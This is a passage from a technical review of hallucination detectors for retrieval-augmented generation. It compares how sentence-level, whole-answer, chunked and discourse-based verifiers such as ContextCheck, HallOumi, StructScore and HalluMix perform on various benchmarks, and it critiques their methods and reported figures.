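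LettuceDetect's results show how much familiarity with a dataset can matter. It scored close to or below 50 on Context_MediaSum and Context_MeetingBank, but on Context_RAGTruth, which draws on a collection it had trained on, only the two versions of ContextCheck beat it among the small verifiers. *RAGognizer* (2026) found the same pattern in a comparison of detectors for question answering. The larger LettuceDetect model had an AUC-ROC of 91.9 percent on RAGTruth questions but only 61 to 77 percent on three other datasets. ContextCheck had also trained on RAGTruth, so its 4-point lead over LettuceDetect on Context_RAGTruth is a fairer comparison than its leads of more than 40 points on the other two.

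The medical results are the best evidence that ContextCheck learned something more general. It had no specific medical training, yet it beat the next-best small verifier on MedHallu by 10 points. Yin and colleagues did not report a version without context on that test, so the lead could come from reading the earlier sentences or from better training on what counts as support.

ContextCheck still has a practical advantage over rewriting. For the 623 sentences in Context_MediaSum, ContextCheck-Direct took 317 seconds on one graphics processor. Using FastCoref, the small program that *Enoki* also used, to replace pronouns and then running ClearCheck took 340 seconds and gave a macro F1 of only 72.4. Having a large model rewrite every sentence would take at least twice as many model calls. ContextCheck-CoT took longer, at 480 seconds, because it writes out its reasoning.

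### Whole answers against separate sentences

HallOumi also avoids rewriting, but it reads the answer in one pass, so it can check each sentence using later sentences as well as earlier ones. A program numbers the sentences of the source and the answer and gives them to the model with the user's request. For each sentence of the answer, the model returns a verdict, a confidence score, the numbers of the relevant source sentences and a short explanation. According to Oumi, a newer version, HallOumi++, adds labels such as "inferred" and "embellishment".

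On Oumi's own benchmark, HallOumi had a macro F1 of 77.2 percent, compared with 69.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Familiarity may have helped here too, because Llama 3.1 405B produced the benchmark's labels, with human involvement, and Oumi also used data from that model to train HallOumi. The labels seem sound, since a linguist who reviewed 760 of the claims agreed with the labels on 94.5 percent of them.

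In tests by Yin and colleagues, HallOumi's scores hardly changed when GPT-5 rewrote the sentences, as one would expect from a verifier that can already work out the references. Its lower scores must then come mostly from judging the claims less well. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading a whole answer at once makes a verifier miss small errors, but comparing HallOumi with ContextCheck cannot show whether this is the cause, because their training data also differed.

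Yin and colleagues ran a better test, in which the same model checked each summary first as one block and then sentence by sentence, with earlier sentences in view. They gave the model, ContextCheck-Direct, 558 news summaries from the CNN dataset, 57 of which contained a hallucination. In the sentence-by-sentence setup, a summary passed only if every sentence passed.

| Unit that receives a verdict | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
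|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| Each sentence, then combined | 69.0 | 68.5 |

Balanced accuracy rose by almost 5 points, but macro F1 rose by less than one. From these scores and the total of 57 faulty summaries, we can estimate that the model caught about 18 faulty summaries and wrongly flagged about a dozen sound ones when it judged each summary as a block. When it judged sentence by sentence, it caught about 26 but wrongly flagged about 35. The extra catches fit Oukelmoun and colleagues' argument that correct text hides an isolated error when a verifier judges a whole answer. The extra false alarms are typical of a strict rule.

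Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. The experiment also somewhat favors checking sentences separately, because ContextCheck was trained to judge sentences, not blocks of text. Even so, both setups missed more than half of the faulty summaries.

### Marking words while reading the whole answer

Other detectors from 2026 keep the context by reading the whole answer, and still locate errors by marking the exact words that the source does not support. In *SOPO* (2026), Dong, Bai and colleagues describe one they trained with 4 billion parameters.

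During training, a larger model generates a comment and a guiding question after each of the detector's failed attempts, without revealing the answer. The detector then tries again, and its reward depends on how well the words it marks overlap with those that people marked.

On RAGTruth, the overlap between the text the detector marked and the text that was unsupported reached an F1 of 63.3 percent, compared with 51.8 for OpenAI's o3 and 42.9 for GPT-5. GPT-5 found more of the unsupported text (71 percent, against 60), but less than a third of what it marked was unsupported. Much of the difference again comes from training data. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.6, and ordinary training on about 5,000 RAGTruth examples raised this to 58.7. The new method added the last 4.6 points, but it made almost no difference to how well the detector could tell whether an answer contained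 any error (84.8 against 84.7).

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) extended LettuceDetect to code and the output of software tools. The new model has 2 billion parameters and reads the user's request, the source and the full answer. On answers about code, its F1 for marking the characters that were wrong was 0.60, compared with 0.17 for the older LettuceDetect and at most 0.22 for two large general models. The general models often marked correct new code as invented because it did not appear in the source. MiniCheck, which gives one verdict per answer, had perfect recall on this test but a precision of only 0.50, because it flagged nearly every answer and only about half contained an error.

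A detector can also look inside the model that wrote the answer. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the retrieved documents influenced each token. A token late in an answer may show little direct influence because the model had already incorporated the evidence while writing earlier words. *CORTEX* therefore also counts influence that reached the token through the preceding text, which reduces false alarms.

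These designs can still only flag an error if there is a wrong word to mark. Kovács and colleagues created most of their errors by making one or two small replacements in a correct answer, such as a false version number or an invented function name. If an answer presents true events in a misleading order, every word may be supported, so it is unclear which words a detector should mark. Reading the whole answer does not help much if neither the training examples nor the output format allows for an error in how sentences relate to each other.

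### Later corrections, false premises and implied links

ContextCheck never reads the sentences after the one it is judging. Suppose an answer about the observatory begins, "The observatory closed for good in 1943. At least, that is what the town believed until it reopened in 1952." ContextCheck should reject the first sentence, because the source reports a reopening. That verdict is correct for the sentence alone but wrong for the answer, since a reader who continues to the second sentence will not be misled.

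Later text may also help expose an error. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) found that in biographies written by GPT-3, a false sentence made the following ones more likely to be false. The researchers had a model write several possible next sentences and gave these to the detector. When Llama 3.1 8B was simply asked whether a sentence was accurate, its average AUC-ROC was 68.9 percent without these continuations and 71.1 percent with them. The detectors had no source document, and the added sentences were not the ones that followed in the original text, so the result only suggests that a verifier like ContextCheck could gain from reading ahead.

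The same tendency of errors to persist creates a risk for a verifier that reads the preceding sentences. If an answer falsely claims that Lindqvist founded a second observatory, and then adds that "it" had a larger telescope, the verifier must use the false sentence to work out what "it" refers to, but must not assume that sentence is true. The ContextCheck prompt includes this rule, but Yin and colleagues did not separately test how often the model follows it when an earlier sentence is false.

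Reading earlier sentences could help with checking biographies that merge people who share a name. After a sentence about the swimmer Dick Hanley, born in 1936, ContextCheck might link "He died in 1970" to him and reject support from a page about another man of that name. The verifier would have to distinguish the two men in the source, and Yin and colleagues did not test it on such biographies.

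Events retold in a false order are a harder case. GPT-4.1, which selects the context-dependent sentences, is instructed to leave out any sentence that can be checked independently, even if it continues a story. The tests do include false relations stated in a single sentence. Yin and colleagues illustrate this error with an invented example in which a claim attributes a rise in profits to a new phone, but the source only reports both. ContextCheck-Direct caught 79 percent of errors that wrongly combined separate facts, compared with 63 percent for MiniCheck. But neither the selection rule nor the verdicts cover a false sequence created only by the order of true sentences.

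The misleading observatory answer would therefore probably pass. When ContextCheck reaches "The town closed the observatory in 1943", the verifier can see the sentence about the fire but is allowed to use it only to clarify what the new sentence means. The new sentence passes because the source supports the closure. The procedure has no step for checking whether the two sentences together suggest a false cause.

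## Long answers and long sources

ContextCheck restores context from the answer, but a verifier can also lose context from the source document. Many small verifiers accept only a few hundred tokens, far fewer than a contract or a scientific article contains. Detectors therefore cut a long source into chunks, compare each claim with one chunk at a time, and often keep the best result. A chunk that starts with "He denied the charges" does not show who "he" is, and such gaps cause some of the false contradictions that Oukelmoun and colleagues found in HallDetect.

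The evidence for a claim can also be split between two chunks. Yu and colleagues give the example of a free trial's rules. One sentence limits a promotional extension to the free-trial plan, the next limits it to new users who verify their identity, and a later one sets its length at seven days. An answer correctly combines these rules and says that verified new users can extend the free trial once by seven days. A verifier given only two neighboring sentences at a time never has enough evidence for this claim.

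The RT4CHART system therefore checks every claim a second time against the full source. The second check raised F1 from 0.740 to 0.776 on a benchmark of 408 answers, but F1 stayed at 0.845 on another with 2,675 answers.

The second pass seems to have helped mainly by exposing errors in claims that a single chunk had appeared to support. Yu and colleagues attribute the gain to evidence spread across chunks, but finding such evidence would clear claims that the first pass had wrongly rejected, which should raise precision. Precision instead fell slightly, from 0.851 to 0.845, while recall rose from 0.655 to 0.718.

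Chunk size had a clearer effect on false alarms. On the larger benchmark, precision was between 0.64 and 0.68 with chunks of 15 sentences and about 0.77 with chunks of 25 or 35, while recall hardly changed.

### Evidence in separate passages

Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, used a small example to measure the effect of splitting evidence. The claim is that City A is the capital of Country A. One passage says City A is a capital city, and another says it is in Country A. The verifier gave the claim an entailment score of 0.030 with the first passage, 0.117 with the second and 0.632 with both. A checker that scored each passage separately and kept the best score would therefore reject a claim that the two passages together support.

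A low score also doesn't show whether a passage contradicts a claim or is irrelevant to it. "I am a dog" contradicts "I am a cat" and is unrelated to "You are a cat", but the two pairs scored 0.023 and 0.022. A verifier that reads one passage at a time can easily mistake an irrelevant passage for evidence against a claim.

Yang and Huang's remedy is to group related passages before checking the answer:

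1. **Split the sources.** The system cuts the retrieved documents into short segments and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers, so that similar segments are close together.
2. **Build a graph.** It links two segments if the distance between them is no greater than the average distance.
3. **Find the bridges.** It computes the shortest path between every pair of segments and counts how many paths use each link. A link that many paths use tends to connect different groups of related segments.
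4. **Merge segments.** Starting with the most-used links, it joins the segments at either end, up to 1,024 tokens per group.
5. **Score the answer.** A verifier compares the answer with each group, and the system averages the scores, giving more weight to groups that are more relevant to the answer.

In one example, a user asks what position the manager of the football club Tianjin Quanjian previously held, and the answer is "Captain". No single passage identifies Fabio Cannavaro as both the manager and a former captain, so the best score is 0.115, below the threshold of 0.4. After the system merges the two relevant passages, the score is 0.842.

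Yang and Huang tested the method on questions that each require facts from two documents. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, wrote the false answers. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions, where the false answers combine correct facts wrongly. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

| Verifier | Parameters | Alone | With grouped passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 60 million | 52.5% | 82.4% |
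| AlignScore-Large | 400 million | 49.9% | 70.6% |
| MiniCheck | About 1 billion | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 81.1% | 80.2% |

Two of the small verifiers performed close to chance on their own and improved by 20 to 30 points. The largest one did not improve, probably because it could already connect the passages. Removing the grouping step lowered HHEM's accuracy from 82.7 to 63.1 percent, so grouping accounted for most of its improvement.

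Across all difficulty levels, the HHEM version scored 82.4 percent, GPT-4o scored 81.2, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 67.4. The 15-point gap between the HHEM version and Qwen3 contradicts the paper's claim that the HHEM version beats every other system with under a billion parameters by more than 30 points.

The method suits prose better than tables. On RAGTruth answers written from structured data, its F1 was 41.0 percent. HHEM by itself reached 78.3 percent, although it did so by flagging almost every answer.

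Grouping also relies on similarity of meaning rather than logical connection. Yang and Huang acknowledge that their system treats causes, times and other relations alike, and that merged segments may not be in a sensible order. Pages about two people who share a name could be grouped together, so the verifier might accept a biography that mixes facts about both.

### Reading more of the source at once

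A verifier can also be given a longer input. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended a small verifier's input limit to 32,000 tokens in *Fast and Faithful*, enough for many whole contracts. They compared it with a model limited to 8,000 tokens on 337 answers about long documents, about half of which contained planted false passages. Each example averaged about 17,500 tokens, so the 8,000-token model had to cut off part of the input in 95 percent of cases.

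The longer model's recall was 0.55, and the shorter model's was 0.06. The researchers attribute the gap to evidence that was often outside the shorter model's input. This can explain missed contradictions, but one would also expect many false alarms, because a verifier should normally reject a claim when it cannot find support. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the shorter model behaves when its input is cut off.

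A longer input limit also doesn't guarantee that a model can connect distant passages. In a separate test, the extended model had to recover a hidden word from an earlier mention in the same text. It did this reliably when the mention was up to about 2,000 tokens away, but did poorly beyond 4,000. On short documents, it was also somewhat worse than the shorter-context model at marking unsupported tokens, with an F1 of 0.53 against 0.62.

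Legal cases can exceed even this limit. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) covers summaries of cases whose documents often total more than 100,000 tokens. Its AI agent searches the documents for items on a checklist, such as the filing date or a settlement. The agent used at least 36 percent fewer tokens than methods that read everything at once or chunk by chunk, with competitive results. Because it starts from the source, it can also find omissions. Dou and colleagues found that omissions were a bigger problem than hallucinations in summaries by 12 leading models.

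### Where errors occur in long summaries

A program that has to cut a document can choose better places to cut. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) does this with Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes how the parts of a text fit together.

The theory represents a text as a tree. The smallest parts, called elementary discourse units, are clauses or phrases. They combine into sentences, paragraphs and the whole text. Each connection has a label, such as "elaboration", "contrast" or "condition". In many connections, one part is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the other is a satellite, which adds to it. In "The town closed the observatory in 1943 because it could not buy fuel", the closure is the nucleus and the reason is the satellite.

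Zhong and Litman used an automatic parser to build such trees for 293 summaries of scientific articles and government reports. People had already labeled 320 errors in the summaries' 3,138 sentences, using the FRANK categories.

Errors were somewhat more common in sentences with a complex structure. Sentences with only one discourse unit made up 23 percent of the error-free sentences and about 16 percent of the faulty ones (weighted by the number of errors of each type). This may be partly because longer sentences contain more statements that can be wrong.

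The pattern also varied by type of error. About 89 percent of sentences with coreference errors had several units within a single branch of the tree, compared with 69 percent of error-free sentences, but there were only nine coreference errors. For wrong links between sentences, the figure was 63 percent, slightly below the error-free figure. This makes sense, because a wrong link does not depend on how complex either sentence is.

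Zhong and Litman also found that errors were more common in supporting details than in main points. They give each sentence a depth score, which, despite its name, is higher when the sentence's main point belongs near the top of the tree. Sentences with errors had clearly lower scores.

### How StructScore uses the tree

Their method, StructScore, uses these findings to adjust the scores that an existing verifier gives to the sentences of a summary. The first adjustment uses the depth score:

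$$f(s_i) = s_i^{\,1 + (\bar{x} - x_i)}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the verifier's score for a sentence, between 0 and 1, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the sentence's depth score divided by the maximum depth of the tree, and *x̄* is the average of *x<sub>i</sub>* for the summary. Suppose the verifier gives a sentence 0.80. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is 0.2 below *x̄*, the exponent is 1.2 and the score falls to 0.77. If it is 0.2 above, the exponent is 0.8 and the score rises to 0.84.

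The second adjustment lowers the scores of complex sentences:

$$s_i^* = f(s_i)^{\,1 + \alpha h_i}$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the height of the sentence's own part of the tree, and Zhong and Litman set α to 1. This adjustment has a much larger effect. If the sentence that fell to 0.77 has a height of 2, its score falls again to 0.45. The method then combines the adjusted scores into one score for the summary.

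Reweighting sentence scores does not by itself check the relations between sentences. In the observatory answer that wrongly suggests a fire led to the closure, each sentence is true and should score close to 1. The adjustments raise scores to a power, which barely changes a score that close to 1. The parser may label one sentence as the cause of another, but StructScore doesn't compare that label with the source. Zhong and Litman acknowledge that they don't use these labels and suggest doing so in future work.

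StructScore also changes how the source is divided. AlignScore normally cuts a document into consecutive chunks of about 350 tokens, and MiniCheck uses about 500. In one government report, such a cut separated a sentence about reviewing a sample of ship safety plans from the next one, which explained how investigators had chosen the sample. StructScore first divides the document where its discourse tree divides. In one example, the parser finds 688 discourse units, and the first division comes after unit 648. A second level would divide the first part again after unit 325. StructScore then applies the ordinary chunking to any parts that are still too long.

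The table gives AUC-ROC as a percentage for summaries from eight collections. MiniCheck scores each sentence separately here. "New chunks" uses only the first division of the tree, and "both" adds the reweighting.

| Summaries of | MiniCheck | Reweighted | New chunks | Both | AlignScore | AlignScore, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (XSum) | 79.6 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.2 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 71.0 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
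| Several news articles | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.8 | 38.5 | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| Meetings | 60.7 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 56.5 | 60.1 |
| Government reports | 83.2 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Scientific articles | 78.7 | 79.4 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| Chemistry articles | 59.7 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| Legal opinions | 61.1 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 59.8 |

The gains are largest on long documents. With both changes, MiniCheck scored 86.3 on scientific articles, compared with 67.8 for a GPT-4o model from May 2024. But the new chunks lowered AlignScore's score on legal opinions from 73.5 to 59.4, while reweighting alone raised it to 76.6. On summaries of several news articles, the changes took MiniCheck from slightly better than guessing to worse than guessing. Across the five collections from the DiverSumm benchmark (several news articles, meetings, government reports,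 scientific articles and chemistry articles), MiniCheck averaged 68.0 without the changes and 67.3 with both.

Zhong and Litman also used three collections with graded human ratings, two of medical articles and one of other scientific articles. On these, the full method raised MiniCheck's rank correlation with the ratings by about a point or less. AlignScore's correlation rose 6.5 points on one medical collection and fell 4.5 on the other.

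Separate tests of the two adjustments suggest that the depth score contributes little. On scientific articles, reweighting by height alone raised AlignScore from 77.5 to 81.2, while the depth score alone raised it to 77.7. Using both also gave 81.2. MiniCheck gained less from either adjustment, but height again helped more than depth. The gain therefore comes mostly from treating complex sentences as riskier, and a measure of sentence length might also identify those sentences.

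The larger gains are less certain for two reasons. Zhong and Litman measured them on the same government reports and scientific articles in which they had found their discourse patterns. Their description also suggests that they applied AlignScore's 350-token limit to MiniCheck's new chunks too. If so, some of MiniCheck's gain could come from smaller chunks instead of better boundaries.

*Beyond Chunking* (2025) uses the same theory to find evidence. Its system organizes a long document by its discourse tree and retrieves passages from the tree to answer questions. This could help a verifier find the right part of a source, but the verifier would still need a separate step to check the relations in an answer.

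### Learning which chunks matter

A detector can learn how to combine chunks instead of relying on a parser. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) cut both the source and the answer into 256-token chunks, up to 32 for the source and 8 for the answer. A small language model, RoBERTa, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content. An attention layer, which learns how much each chunk should influence the others, combines these lists into one. The system uses the combined list to classify the whole answer as sound or hallucinated.

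This design can combine evidence from several chunks, unlike a method that takes the best score from any one chunk. But RoBERTa compresses each chunk before the system compares it with the rest, so the system may lose a date or a name. The system also gives only one verdict for the whole answer, so a reviewer would still have to find the error.

The researchers tested it on BookSum, a collection of book chapters with summaries written by experts. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o either added a sentence with invented information or rewrote one sentence to contradict the original.

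| Detector | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, with GPT-4o mini | 52.1% | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, whole summary | 53.1% | 78.7% | 57.4% |
| Learned pooling | 54.5% | 73.2% | 67.2% |

RefChecker, which splits a summary into claims and checks each one, did slightly worse than the same model when it was given the whole summary. Liu and colleagues suggest that splitting may be less effective when the source is long. All three detectors had low precision, given that about half of the summaries contained an error.

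The new system's lead in balanced accuracy is doubtful because its figures are inconsistent. For the other two detectors, precision, recall and balanced accuracy are consistent if positives make up 48 percent of the test set. With that same share, the new system's precision and recall give a balanced accuracy of about 58 percent, only one point above GPT-4o mini. The reported 67.2 may come from a different decision threshold. The speed advantage is clearer. The new system processes 18.6 summaries per second on eight graphics processors, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service.

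Some of the planted errors may also be detectable without the source. One summary of Machiavelli's *The Prince* was altered to describe mercenaries as "essential" instead of useless, but the following sentences still describe them as unreliable, lazy and expensive. A detector could find this contradiction without reading the chapter. The researchers trained their system on errors of this kind and did not test it without the source, so the results don't show how much it learned to compare a text with its source.

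### HalluMix and the cost of isolated sentences

In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on short and long texts. They work at Quotient AI, which built Quotient Detections, the detector that ranked first.

HalluMix has about 6,500 examples from existing datasets, half of them supported by their sources. Roughly equal numbers come from pairs of short texts labeled for entailment, answers to questions, and summaries. To create false summaries, the researchers paired real summaries with unrelated documents. They cut the sources into chunks of whole sentences and shuffled the chunks to imitate what a search system might return. They also added ten irrelevant chunks to each supported example, but none to the false ones, in case an added chunk happened to support a false answer.

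The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The last two columns are simple averages, one across the six datasets of short text pairs and the other across the three datasets of summaries of scientific, medical and government documents. Ragas first has a language model extract the claims from an answer. Microsoft and Google have not made public the methods behind Azure Groundedness and Vertex AI Grounding.

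| Detector | Unit it checks | All examples | Short text pairs | Summaries of long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | Sentence | 82.1 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Sentence | 80.8 | 90.4 | 56.1 |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | Whole answer | 80.8 | 70.4 | 92.7 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | Claim | 78.7 | 81.5 | 70.0 |
| Azure Groundedness | Not public | 78.4 | 83.6 | 56.1 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Whole answer | 74.9 | 73.5 | 91.1 |
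| Vertex AI Grounding | Not public | 72.7 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

The detectors' ranking nearly reverses between short and long texts. The two sentence-based detectors did best on short pairs but fell by 26 and 34 points on the long summaries, where both detectors that read the whole answer scored above 90. Azure could not process 304 of the longest examples, so its overall figure may be too high.

The sentence-based detectors found nearly all the false summaries but also flagged many sound ones. On government reports, MiniCheck's accuracy was 50.9 percent, so if it caught nearly all the false summaries, it rejected almost every sound one. Emery and colleagues name sentence splitting as a likely cause, because isolated sentences lose their coreference links and other signals from the surrounding text.

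They did not test this by restoring the context, and other features of the benchmark could produce the same pattern. A sentence-based detector flagged a whole summary if it rejected any one sentence, so long summaries would be more likely to be wrongly flagged even if every sentence were clear. Ragas also splits answers, but it did better than both sentence-based detectors on the long summaries. Lynx and HHEM received the source chunks joined into one text, while MiniCheck and Quotient Detections received them as a list, so the effect of splitting the answer cannot be separated from the effect of splitting the source.

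The false summaries also favor detectors that read the whole answer. Because each one comes from an unrelated document, a detector only has to notice that the subject is different. In the BookSum test, by contrast, a detector had to find one wrong sentence in an otherwise accurate summary, and GPT-4o mini did little better than guessing when it read whole summaries. The researchers also assumed that all the original human summaries were sound. If a sentence in one of them contained a detail missing from the source, a detector that correctly rejected it would lose credit.

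Emery and colleagues suggest showing the detector neighboring sentences, or following the sentence checks with a second one that uses the full paragraph. The first idea resembles ContextCheck, where access to earlier sentences raised scores by about four points on tests chosen because they required context. A gain of that size would close only a small part of the 30-point gap on HalluMix's long summaries.
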